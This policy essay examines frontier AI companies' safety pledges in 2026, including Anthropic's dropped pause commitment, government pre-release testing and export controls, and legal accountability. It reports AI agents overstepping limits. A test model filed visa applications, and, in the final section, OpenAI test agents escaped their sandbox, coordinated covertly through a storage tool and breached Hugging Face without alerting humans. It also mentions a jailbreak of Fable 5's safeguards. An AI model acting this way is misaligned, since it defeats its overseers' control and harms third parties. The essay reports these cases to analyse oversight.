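Companies find it hardest to keep to their frameworks when doing so would mean falling behind. They may revise their frameworks, and Anthropic does so often. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and many other companies modelled their frameworks on it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, five of them from 2026. The most important change for the Seoul pledge came in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

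Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy defined successive levels of capability and the safeguards each required. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The earlier policy would eventually have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against theft by states, but that level of protection is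 now only a recommendation for the industry.

#### The reasons

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from shared restraint but anyone who shows restraint alone loses. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

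Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could mean a ruinous delay. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But a rule that punishes a company for honest measurement gives outsiders less reason to believe a favourable result, even if nobody cheats.

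Karnofsky (2026) also argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise had never been as firm as people believed. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. According to Williams and Freund, this escape clause applied in 2023 only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version broadened it to cases where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

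Anthropic's old and new policies both depend on what rivals do. The company used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if others lagged. It now promises weaker safeguards and commits to strengthening them in certain circumstances.

#### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 contains two promises to delay, both for "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has such a model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse.

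If instead a rival is a few months behind and has poor safeguards, Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful, so it has not promised to delay. Given the spread of grades among leading developers, this is the most likely case, and the one in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic would still have to say what it was doing, because its new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. If the company justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, its board and an independent trust must approve the report.

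#### Critics and defenders

Gallagher considers Anthropic's case more important than those of OpenAI, Google and xAI because current laws cannot address this kind of failure. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with California's SB 53, so its detailed policy remained voluntary. Gallagher calls the old version of that policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

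Williams and Freund at first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more favourably on closer study. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They argue that a company that retains a promise it does not mean to honour will eventually have to break it or argue, even when it is untrue, that its models add little risk. They think it better to drop the promise openly and explain why. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and that no other frontier developer explains in a structured way why it decides to proceed.

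Their concerns are nonetheless serious. A pause would have shown governments that a leading company considered the danger real, and a Risk Report with the same conclusion will not have that effect. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and it must submit the reports to outside review only in narrow conditions. It could have bound itself more tightly with little sacrifice, for instance by promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. And if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation than Williams and Freund had seen it do.

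Any developer that believes it is more careful than its competitors can also use the argument about rivals to justify continuing, and few developers believe they are less careful. The argument's strength depends on whether Anthropic's safety research is valuable enough to outweigh the risk of its models, which outsiders can only partly judge.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) provides some evidence on whether the company keeps its newer, softer promises. It records that in October Anthropic met a goal almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method at least as good at finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme together. Anthropic tested an automated system against the results of bounties it ran between April and September. The goal was demanding and had a deadline, but Anthropic both chose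 it and judged that it had met it.

### Escape clauses at other companies

By the time Anthropic published version 3.0, three of its rivals had also made their safeguards conditional. At the Seoul deadline in February 2025, Google's framework stated that the company's adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta's framework promised security measures only as far as was "commercially practicable". Both companies thus answered the Seoul pledge with documents that let them do less, Google if its rivals did less and Meta if the cost was too high.

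OpenAI released the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors, lowering its own protections if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. That version was still in force when the institute gathered its evidence in June 2026.

The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their promises to pause unilaterally. Some of them had the weakening clauses in place by the deadline or soon after, so their commitments are better described as conditional from the start than as eroded over time. The clauses can also trigger one another. If OpenAI may relax its safeguards because Google has, and Google's adoption of safeguards depends on the rest of the field, a single careless release could loosen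 several frameworks at once.

### Whether dropping the pause breaks the Seoul text

The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and they did not make this conditional on what rivals did. They could change their approaches, provided that they published the changes and the reasons.

Anthropic complied on procedure by publishing version 3.0 with a list of changes and a long explanation, which is more than many companies do when they revise a policy. But the signatories reserved the right to change how they would achieve the agreed outcomes as the science developed, and only part of Anthropic's explanation concerns such developments, such as its view that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid. The reason it gave for dropping the pause was competition, which is not a development in the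 science. The pause is also not just another method, since the signatories promised to refuse to build the model when every method had failed.

A defender of Anthropic could reply that the company sets its own thresholds. The Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, allows thresholds to be defined by capabilities, estimates of risk and "other relevant risk factors". Anthropic could therefore decide that a risk is intolerable only if it adds much to the danger other developers already create. This reading is possible, but it would make the promise nearly worthless, because each company could do more without reaching its limit as the industry became more reckless.

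A better defence is that the pledge concerns conduct, and nobody has shown that Anthropic kept developing a model after concluding that it could not keep the risk below its threshold. On this view, which is probably the fairest reading of the evidence, the company has withdrawn its assurance that it would stop but has not yet failed to stop. Version 3.0 no longer includes what the Seoul text calls for in a framework for the most dangerous models. Whether Anthropic breaks its pledge on the models themselves depends on what it does when it reaches a threshold.

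### Reaching a threshold in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

The company had redefined this threshold twice in the meantime. Until February, a model reached the lower of two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with a single higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

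Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). Under this version, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

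A sceptic would expect a company that sets its own limits to raise a threshold as its models approach it, and the removal of the entry-level threshold fits that suspicion. But the word "expects" makes the threshold stricter, because it lets the threshold apply before the acceleration has happened. Anthropic relied on that word in November, when it based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress and did not claim that current models had met the threshold. The day before, in the documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model itself did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

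Under Anthropic's earlier policy, reaching the top research threshold without the required safeguards would have meant a pause. Anthropic has replaced the pause with commitments that include ambitious security research, keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development work, and an external review of its Risk Report.

Anthropic then paused anyway, at least in part. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This went further than the steps listed in its policy, and it counts against the simplest cynical explanation, that a company drops a promise to pause because it never intends to pause. But the pause applied to general release,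 while the Seoul promise also covers development. A company that has not promised to pause can also resume whenever it chooses without breaking a promise.

Amodei made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) sets out these principles, which include compulsory testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that a company that blames a collective action problem for its retreat should ask governments to solve it, and by the end of the year Amodei was publicly doing so.

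## Government testing before release, and how voluntary it is

Amodei now wants compulsory testing, which would replace an arrangement based on promises. That arrangement began with the Bletchley plan of November 2023, under which governments would help test models before and after release. Governments have gained much more access since then. The American government has also shown that it can take a model off the market, using a power unrelated to testing.

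### What testers have obtained since Bletchley

Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models. By the end of 2024, the American institute had announced agreements for access to models with only OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let it test their models. According to *US to safety test new AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, CAISI said it had already carried out 40 evaluations, some on leading unreleased models. It did not identify any model that it had kept off the market, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the tests changed a company's plans.

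These agreements give the testers access but no veto. If CAISI found a model dangerous, it could tell the company and other officials, but the company would decide what to do next.

### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking, and the administration began to consider more formal oversight. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recounts that some officials publicly compared this to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them. The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review period, which the order cut to a maximum of 30 days.

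The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive systems, consults other officials and decides which models qualify.

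The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company finishing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. These partners would get the model before the public does. They might be operators of critical infrastructure, who could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the model.

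Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be within the framework, and one that never came forward would break no rule. The order also defines coverage by hacking ability alone, so it would not cover a model that gave dangerous help with pathogens but was mediocre at hacking, even though companies promised in 2023 to test for risks including biological weapons.

There is a sound reason to classify the threshold. If the hacking tests were published, attackers could learn what the NSA can detect, and developers could train their models to the tests, as they could with xAI's limit on lying. But because the threshold is secret, a company cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company that skipped the review should have taken part.

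Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This concession is smaller than it seems. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, that the order invokes none, and that the courts would have quickly blocked the attempt. The concession also covers only that section. Elsewhere the order preserves any authority that existing law gives to a government department, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports, which would soon matter a great deal.

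### The export controls on Anthropic

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. They can apply even inside the United States, where the law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A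 US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called it the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also said that CAISI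 researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Anthropic made this argument in its defence just after the government had blocked its product, and the government has published no detailed case of its own. Still, Anthropic's comparison with other models is specific enough for rivals or officials to contradict if it were wrong.

The episode is awkward for anyone who sees testing before release as the solution. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government acted anyway. Perhaps the tests missed something that Amazon's researchers then found, which would support the Bletchley plan's idea of testing after release as well as before. Or perhaps the officials who sent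 the letter applied a stricter standard than the officials who did the testing. Either way, a company that cooperates with testers has no assurance that it can then sell its model.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small automated system that blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after losing it. Trump had signed an order four weeks earlier that disclaimed any system of approval, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos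 5* reported.

On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic published commitments to it. When a model materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give designated officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help them. It will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for official research. These commitments are more definite than anything companies agreed to at Bletchley, but Anthropic did not set a minimum testing period or promise to hold back a model if the testers objected.

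### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. It called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems.

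According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which drew on reporting by The Information, the administration would approve customers one by one. The request followed concerns in the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. The administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch.

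OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's position. The legal difference is clear, since Anthropic received a directive and OpenAI a request. The commercial difference was smaller because both companies had a finished model that most of their customers could not use until the government agreed.

### The August framework

The agencies completed the framework at the start of August, and officials took company representatives through the unpublished text at a closed White House meeting on 4 August. But they also said they would hold a public event to promote the framework later that month, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). People in the industry worried that companies that were not at the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

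The public's information comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that to be covered, a model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. These criteria seem to go beyond the hacking ability in the June order, but it is hard to say how far without definitions. "Closed-source" excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told the companies they might later extend the framework to these models.

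In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) observed that open models did not yet match the best American ones, which would justify giving them less attention. A capability threshold would achieve that without an exemption, because weaker models would fall below it. The exemption therefore matters only for open models strong enough to be covered, and these are the models for which a test before release is most valuable. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours, but a company that releases the weights of a dangerous model cannot get them back. The government could not expect Chinese developers to volunteer for a review in any case, but Meta and Nvidia, which both favour open models, were at the meeting.

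It is also unclear who else may see a model early. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish which "trusted partners" would qualify, or whether foreign governments could. The Bletchley plan was for more than one government to help with testing, and Britain's institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch. If the framework restricted such access, American companies might have to choose between keeping their promise to one government and following the terms of another. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, listed sharing with foreign governments and which models the framework covers among the issues still unresolved.

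### A licence in all but name?

Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has made the fullest argument that the United States now licenses frontier models. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one created it. He says the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. He sees the June controls as an implicit threat to every later model, which makes the framework "voluntary" in name only.

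Critics on the right reached the same conclusion earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a 26 June post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto involuntary system of preapproval. The administration's position is still that participation is voluntary and that nothing in the framework creates a licence, as the order states.

The administration is right that the framework is not formally a licensing system. A licensing authority normally has a statute behind it, an application procedure and a penalty for selling without permission, and the framework is not known to have any of these. Most releases since 2023 have also gone ahead without any visible act of approval. Conner's case rests on two episodes within a month, which is thin evidence of a system. His argument is still plausible because in both episodes the government's consent decided when the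 public got the model.

### The October instruction to report incidents

The administration made another demand in October, when its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products. The task force was responding to a State Department spokesman's statement that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as the task force's first "action". Its leaders warned the companies that late notification, inadequate fixes and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

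The instruction is worded like an order, but the task force has no statutory authority and has not named a law that obliges companies to comply. It held its first official meeting that week and discussed no new laws or rules, Stan reported, citing Bloomberg. The September accord contains no duty to report. Trump's June order told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but that concerns existing crimes, not reporting. Hacking offences also generally require intent, which would be hard to show when a test model has done something its developer did not want. California's SB 53 has its own reporting duty, but a federal task force does not enforce state law.

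The instruction is therefore a request with a warning attached, and companies cannot know what the warning means. It is also vague about what they must report. A model that files a visa application has clearly gone wrong, but one that ignores a command during a test might or might not count as rogue. When the government asked for the reports, it had no dedicated system for receiving them, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, still had to build one.

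The government was also unusually well placed in the visa case, because the State Department handles visas and the evidence landed in its own systems. Most incidents will leave traces only in the logs of a company or of a victim that may not notice them. Where officials have no other source, the arrangement depends on the company's candour. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, argued at an event reported by the institute that voluntary reports had proven insufficient, and called for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate serious incidents.

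### When consent stops being consent

If a voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires, then OpenAI's limited release was one, and so were Anthropic's promises of 30 June, although Anthropic made them on the day the government allowed it to sell its model again. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 was not one, because the company was obeying a legal directive. This definition is accurate about the law but shows little about how free the companies were.

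Nearly every pledge is made under some pressure, so pressure alone does not make a pledge involuntary. One way to judge how voluntary a pledge is is to compare what would happen to a company that refused with what would have happened if nobody had asked. If the two are the same, the request was an invitation. If a company that refuses misses out on something the government was free to give or withhold, such as early sight of official test results, the pledge is part of a bargain. If the government would respond by harming the company when it otherwise would not, the company is facing a threat. Threats vary in how likely they are, how soon they would take effect and how much harm they would do.

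| Case | What the government wanted | What a refusal could have brought | How much choice the company had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | Eight public promises | A law some years later, which would also cover companies that had signed | A good deal |
| Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | No access to two models for foreigners | Breach of a legal directive | None |
| OpenAI, 26 June 2026 | A limited release of GPT-5.6 | Possibly controls like Anthropic's. No public evidence that officials threatened them | Little, probably |
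| Anthropic's commitments, 30 June 2026 | Closer cooperation on testing | Unknown. The government lifted its controls the same day | Unclear |
| August 2026 framework | Early access for up to 30 days | National security scrutiny and damage to the company's reputation | Little for the leading closed developers, more for others |
| October 2026 instruction | Reports and fixes after incidents | An unnamed penalty | Unclear |

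The main difference between 2023 and 2026 is who could carry out the threat. Biden could warn of legislation, but Congress would have had to pass it, and a company could reasonably bet that Congress would not. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted alone, and Anthropic's two models were offline the same day.

A workable threshold, then, is that consent stops meaning much when officials who make a request can impose the same result by themselves, can do it quickly, and have given the company good reason to expect that they will. The OpenAI case clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is likely but unproven. OpenAI had watched the government disable its rival Anthropic's best model two weeks earlier, but Anthropic had a long-running dispute with the administration and OpenAI did not. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate, since it had been previewing its plans to officials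 before they asked for a limit.

*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Ji called the August arrangement a system of soft compliance, in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. On Ji's account, the framework is optional until then, so the companies with the most capable models have the least choice.

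A request is not improper just because the recipient has little choice. If a health inspector suggests that a restaurant close for a week, the owner has little choice, knowing that the inspector could order it. Few people would object, because the inspector works from a published code, has to give reasons, and can be overruled on appeal. Anthropic received a letter without details, under an unpublished standard. A stronger threat makes a pledge weaker evidence of a company's own willingness, but whether the pressure is legitimate depends more on the rules around it.

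### The case for informal pressure

Defenders of this kind of pressure can point out that it worked where goodwill had been slow. Thirteen months after Bletchley, the American institute had public agreements with only two developers. In June 2026, government pressure led to a stronger safeguard on Fable 5 within three weeks and a staged launch of GPT-5.6. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity, which the industry had lacked. Some of this was already under way, but the June events sped it up.

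There was also no faster lawful route. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could do great damage while a bill was in committee. Even Conner accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials who rely on requests can also adjust them to each model and drop them when they prove unnecessary, as they did with GPT-5.6 after 12 days.

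In June, Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in its *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* that the order was a good start but needed more robust policy to follow. Pressure is easiest to defend as a stopgap until such policy exists.

### The case against

Anthropic's strongest complaint was that a standard of recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all developers from releasing models, because nobody knows how to make one that resists every jailbreak. Without a published standard, a company cannot tell whether the government has treated it like its rivals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and imposed after the fact.

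A government that can block a company's revenue can also ask for things unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that such concessions might serve the public at first and later be used to restrict speech. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. The example is hypothetical, but the administration's relations with Anthropic make it somewhat more plausible. Since February the Defense Department had been trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over its contract. Nobody has shown that the dispute influenced the export controls, but the reasons for the controls are unpublished, so it remains possible.

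Informal pressure is also hard to challenge in court. If the government refused a company a formal permit, the company could sue on the grounds that no statute authorised the refusal, and Just Security expected the government to lose. But a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest. The government therefore gains more from keeping its requirements voluntary the weaker its legal position is. Even a company that could sue has reason not to if it depends on the same officials for contracts and export licences.

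Government controls can also discourage the testing and reporting that security depends on. The controls on Fable 5 began with a report by researchers at Amazon, a partner of Anthropic. If a minor finding can take a partner's product off the market for 19 days, researchers may hesitate to write it up, and companies may be slower to invite them in. The October instruction could similarly discourage companies from reporting incidents, because a prompt report gives officials grounds to act against the company, and an unreported incident may never be discovered.

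Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what criteria it used and what had justified the limits on Anthropic. They wanted Congress to replace changing instructions with public rules. TechCentral.ie reported a similar view from Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Rasser said that the country still lacked a predictable process based in statute, and that a framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

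Anthropic and Conner both want the government to keep the power to stop a dangerous release. On the night it switched off its models, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Under either proposal, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to explain why.

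## Who can hold a company to its pledge

Conner wants the government to explain itself when it blocks a model. The public can demand the same of a company that breaks a pledge, but accountability also requires someone who is entitled to the explanation, has the information to judge it, and can impose a consequence. A newspaper may learn that a company skipped a test, but the company can decline to comment. An auditor may receive a full explanation without having the power to act on it.

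| Who | Entitled to an explanation? | Information | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes, by legal demand | Documents and sworn testimony | An order, then penalties for breaking it |
| Investors | Yes, on matters that affect the share price | Company filings, and more if a lawsuit proceeds | Damages, or fines from the securities regulator |
| Private plaintiffs | Only if a court accepts their case | Published reports, then documents the court orders the company to hand over | Damages or an injunction |
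| Super Intelligence Force | By agreement with the companies | What the companies report | None announced |
| External auditors | By contract | What the contract allows | None of their own |
| Congress | Yes, by subpoena | Documents and testimony | A new law, or a referral to prosecutors |
| Press and public | No | What companies publish and insiders leak | Damage to reputation |

The legal powers in the table come from the Constitution and from general laws on consumer protection, securities and hacking, not from any pledge. A pledge therefore matters legally only if one of those laws applies to it.

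### Broken promises as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A company does not have to promise anything, but a promise that misleads its customers can break this law.

To prove deception under its 1983 policy, the FTC has to show that a company's statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

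A pledge becomes easier to enforce when a company repeats it to customers as a fact. If an AI company told business customers in March 2027 that an independent auditor monitors its models, when the auditor it hired in December had not started work, the FTC would have a strong case, because the claim is false and a customer might well choose the product because of it. The FTC would have a harder time if the company had signed the White House accord but never hired an auditor or mentioned one in its marketing. The company could argue that it had intended to hire one, and that few people chose its chatbot because of a text the president posted on social media. A promise as vague as "robust" controls would be especially hard to enforce.

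The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has made no promise. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

A first case usually ends in an order, not a fine. The order turns the promise into a legal duty, and violating the order can be expensive. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. Eight years later, in 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

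The day after the White House lunch, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). On the day of the lunch, Trump had listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI and, as Duball noticed, left out the FTC. The investigation had begun in the summer, and on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and that the FTC planned to compel top executives to testify. A deceptive claim about safety would most likely appear in marketing.

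The FTC has not accused either company of anything. It has brought cases over exaggerated claims for AI products, including one in 2024 against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". No publicly known FTC case has enforced a frontier AI company's safety pledge.

States have similar consumer laws, and some have already sued. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI released a harmful product "while falsely assuring users it was safe", according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) adds that Florida wants the court to make the company comply with the state's deceptive practices law. In September the state also requested a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without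 independent oversight. The injunction would impose a stronger version of the outside check that the accord leaves to the companies. A group of other attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. These cases concern OpenAI's statements to ChatGPT users rather than its pledges to presidents, but they will help settle how well a company must be able to support a claim that its AI is safe.

### What companies tell their investors

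Securities law similarly bars a company from misleading investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Both the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors who lost money can sue, whereas only the government can sue under section 5 of the FTC Act.

Investors who sue over shares they bought on the open market must generally prove that the company made a false or misleading statement of an important fact, did so knowingly or recklessly, and caused their loss. They must also show reliance, which courts often presume if the shares trade in an efficient market. Investors who can trace their shares to a public offering face an easier test, because they can sue the company over an important misstatement in its registration document without proving intent. Anthropic, which has filed to go public, said in its registration document in November that it had met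 its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Investors could hold the company liable if that statement, or others in the document about its safeguards, turned out to be false.

Safety claims have led to penalties under these laws before. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. But judges often dismiss suits based on codes of conduct because they read the codes as aspirational. Most of the language in the AI pledges is closer to a code of conduct than to a claim about a particular aircraft.

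Companies can also protect themselves by warning investors about risks. Duball, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that errors or misalignment in autonomous systems could have real-world consequences. Investors who have read this will struggle to argue that an incident surprised them.

Even a strong securities case protects only people who held or bought shares. If a company skips an audit and the share price never moves, investors have no loss to sue over. No publicly known judgment or settlement in an investor case has depended on a frontier safety pledge.

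### The Hugging Face suit

Private plaintiffs can sometimes sue over a harm without relying on the pledges. On 29 September, the day of the lunch, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a complaint against OpenAI in San Francisco. The group's central claim, quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), is that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

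Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the allegations. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model without the filters it uses on public products. The agents were supposed to have no internet access except to an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool for storing software. They used the tool as a covert message board, found a flaw in it that let them reach the internet by 26 May, and took administrator control of it a month later. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July.

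According to the complaint, on 10 and 11 July agents used leaked credentials to approach Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They uploaded a malicious dataset that made its servers reveal confidential information, and in under 13 hours they gained administrator access to several groups of its machines. About 700 agents took part. METR found in its report on the incident that some of the agents had reasoned that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and that none tried to alert a human.

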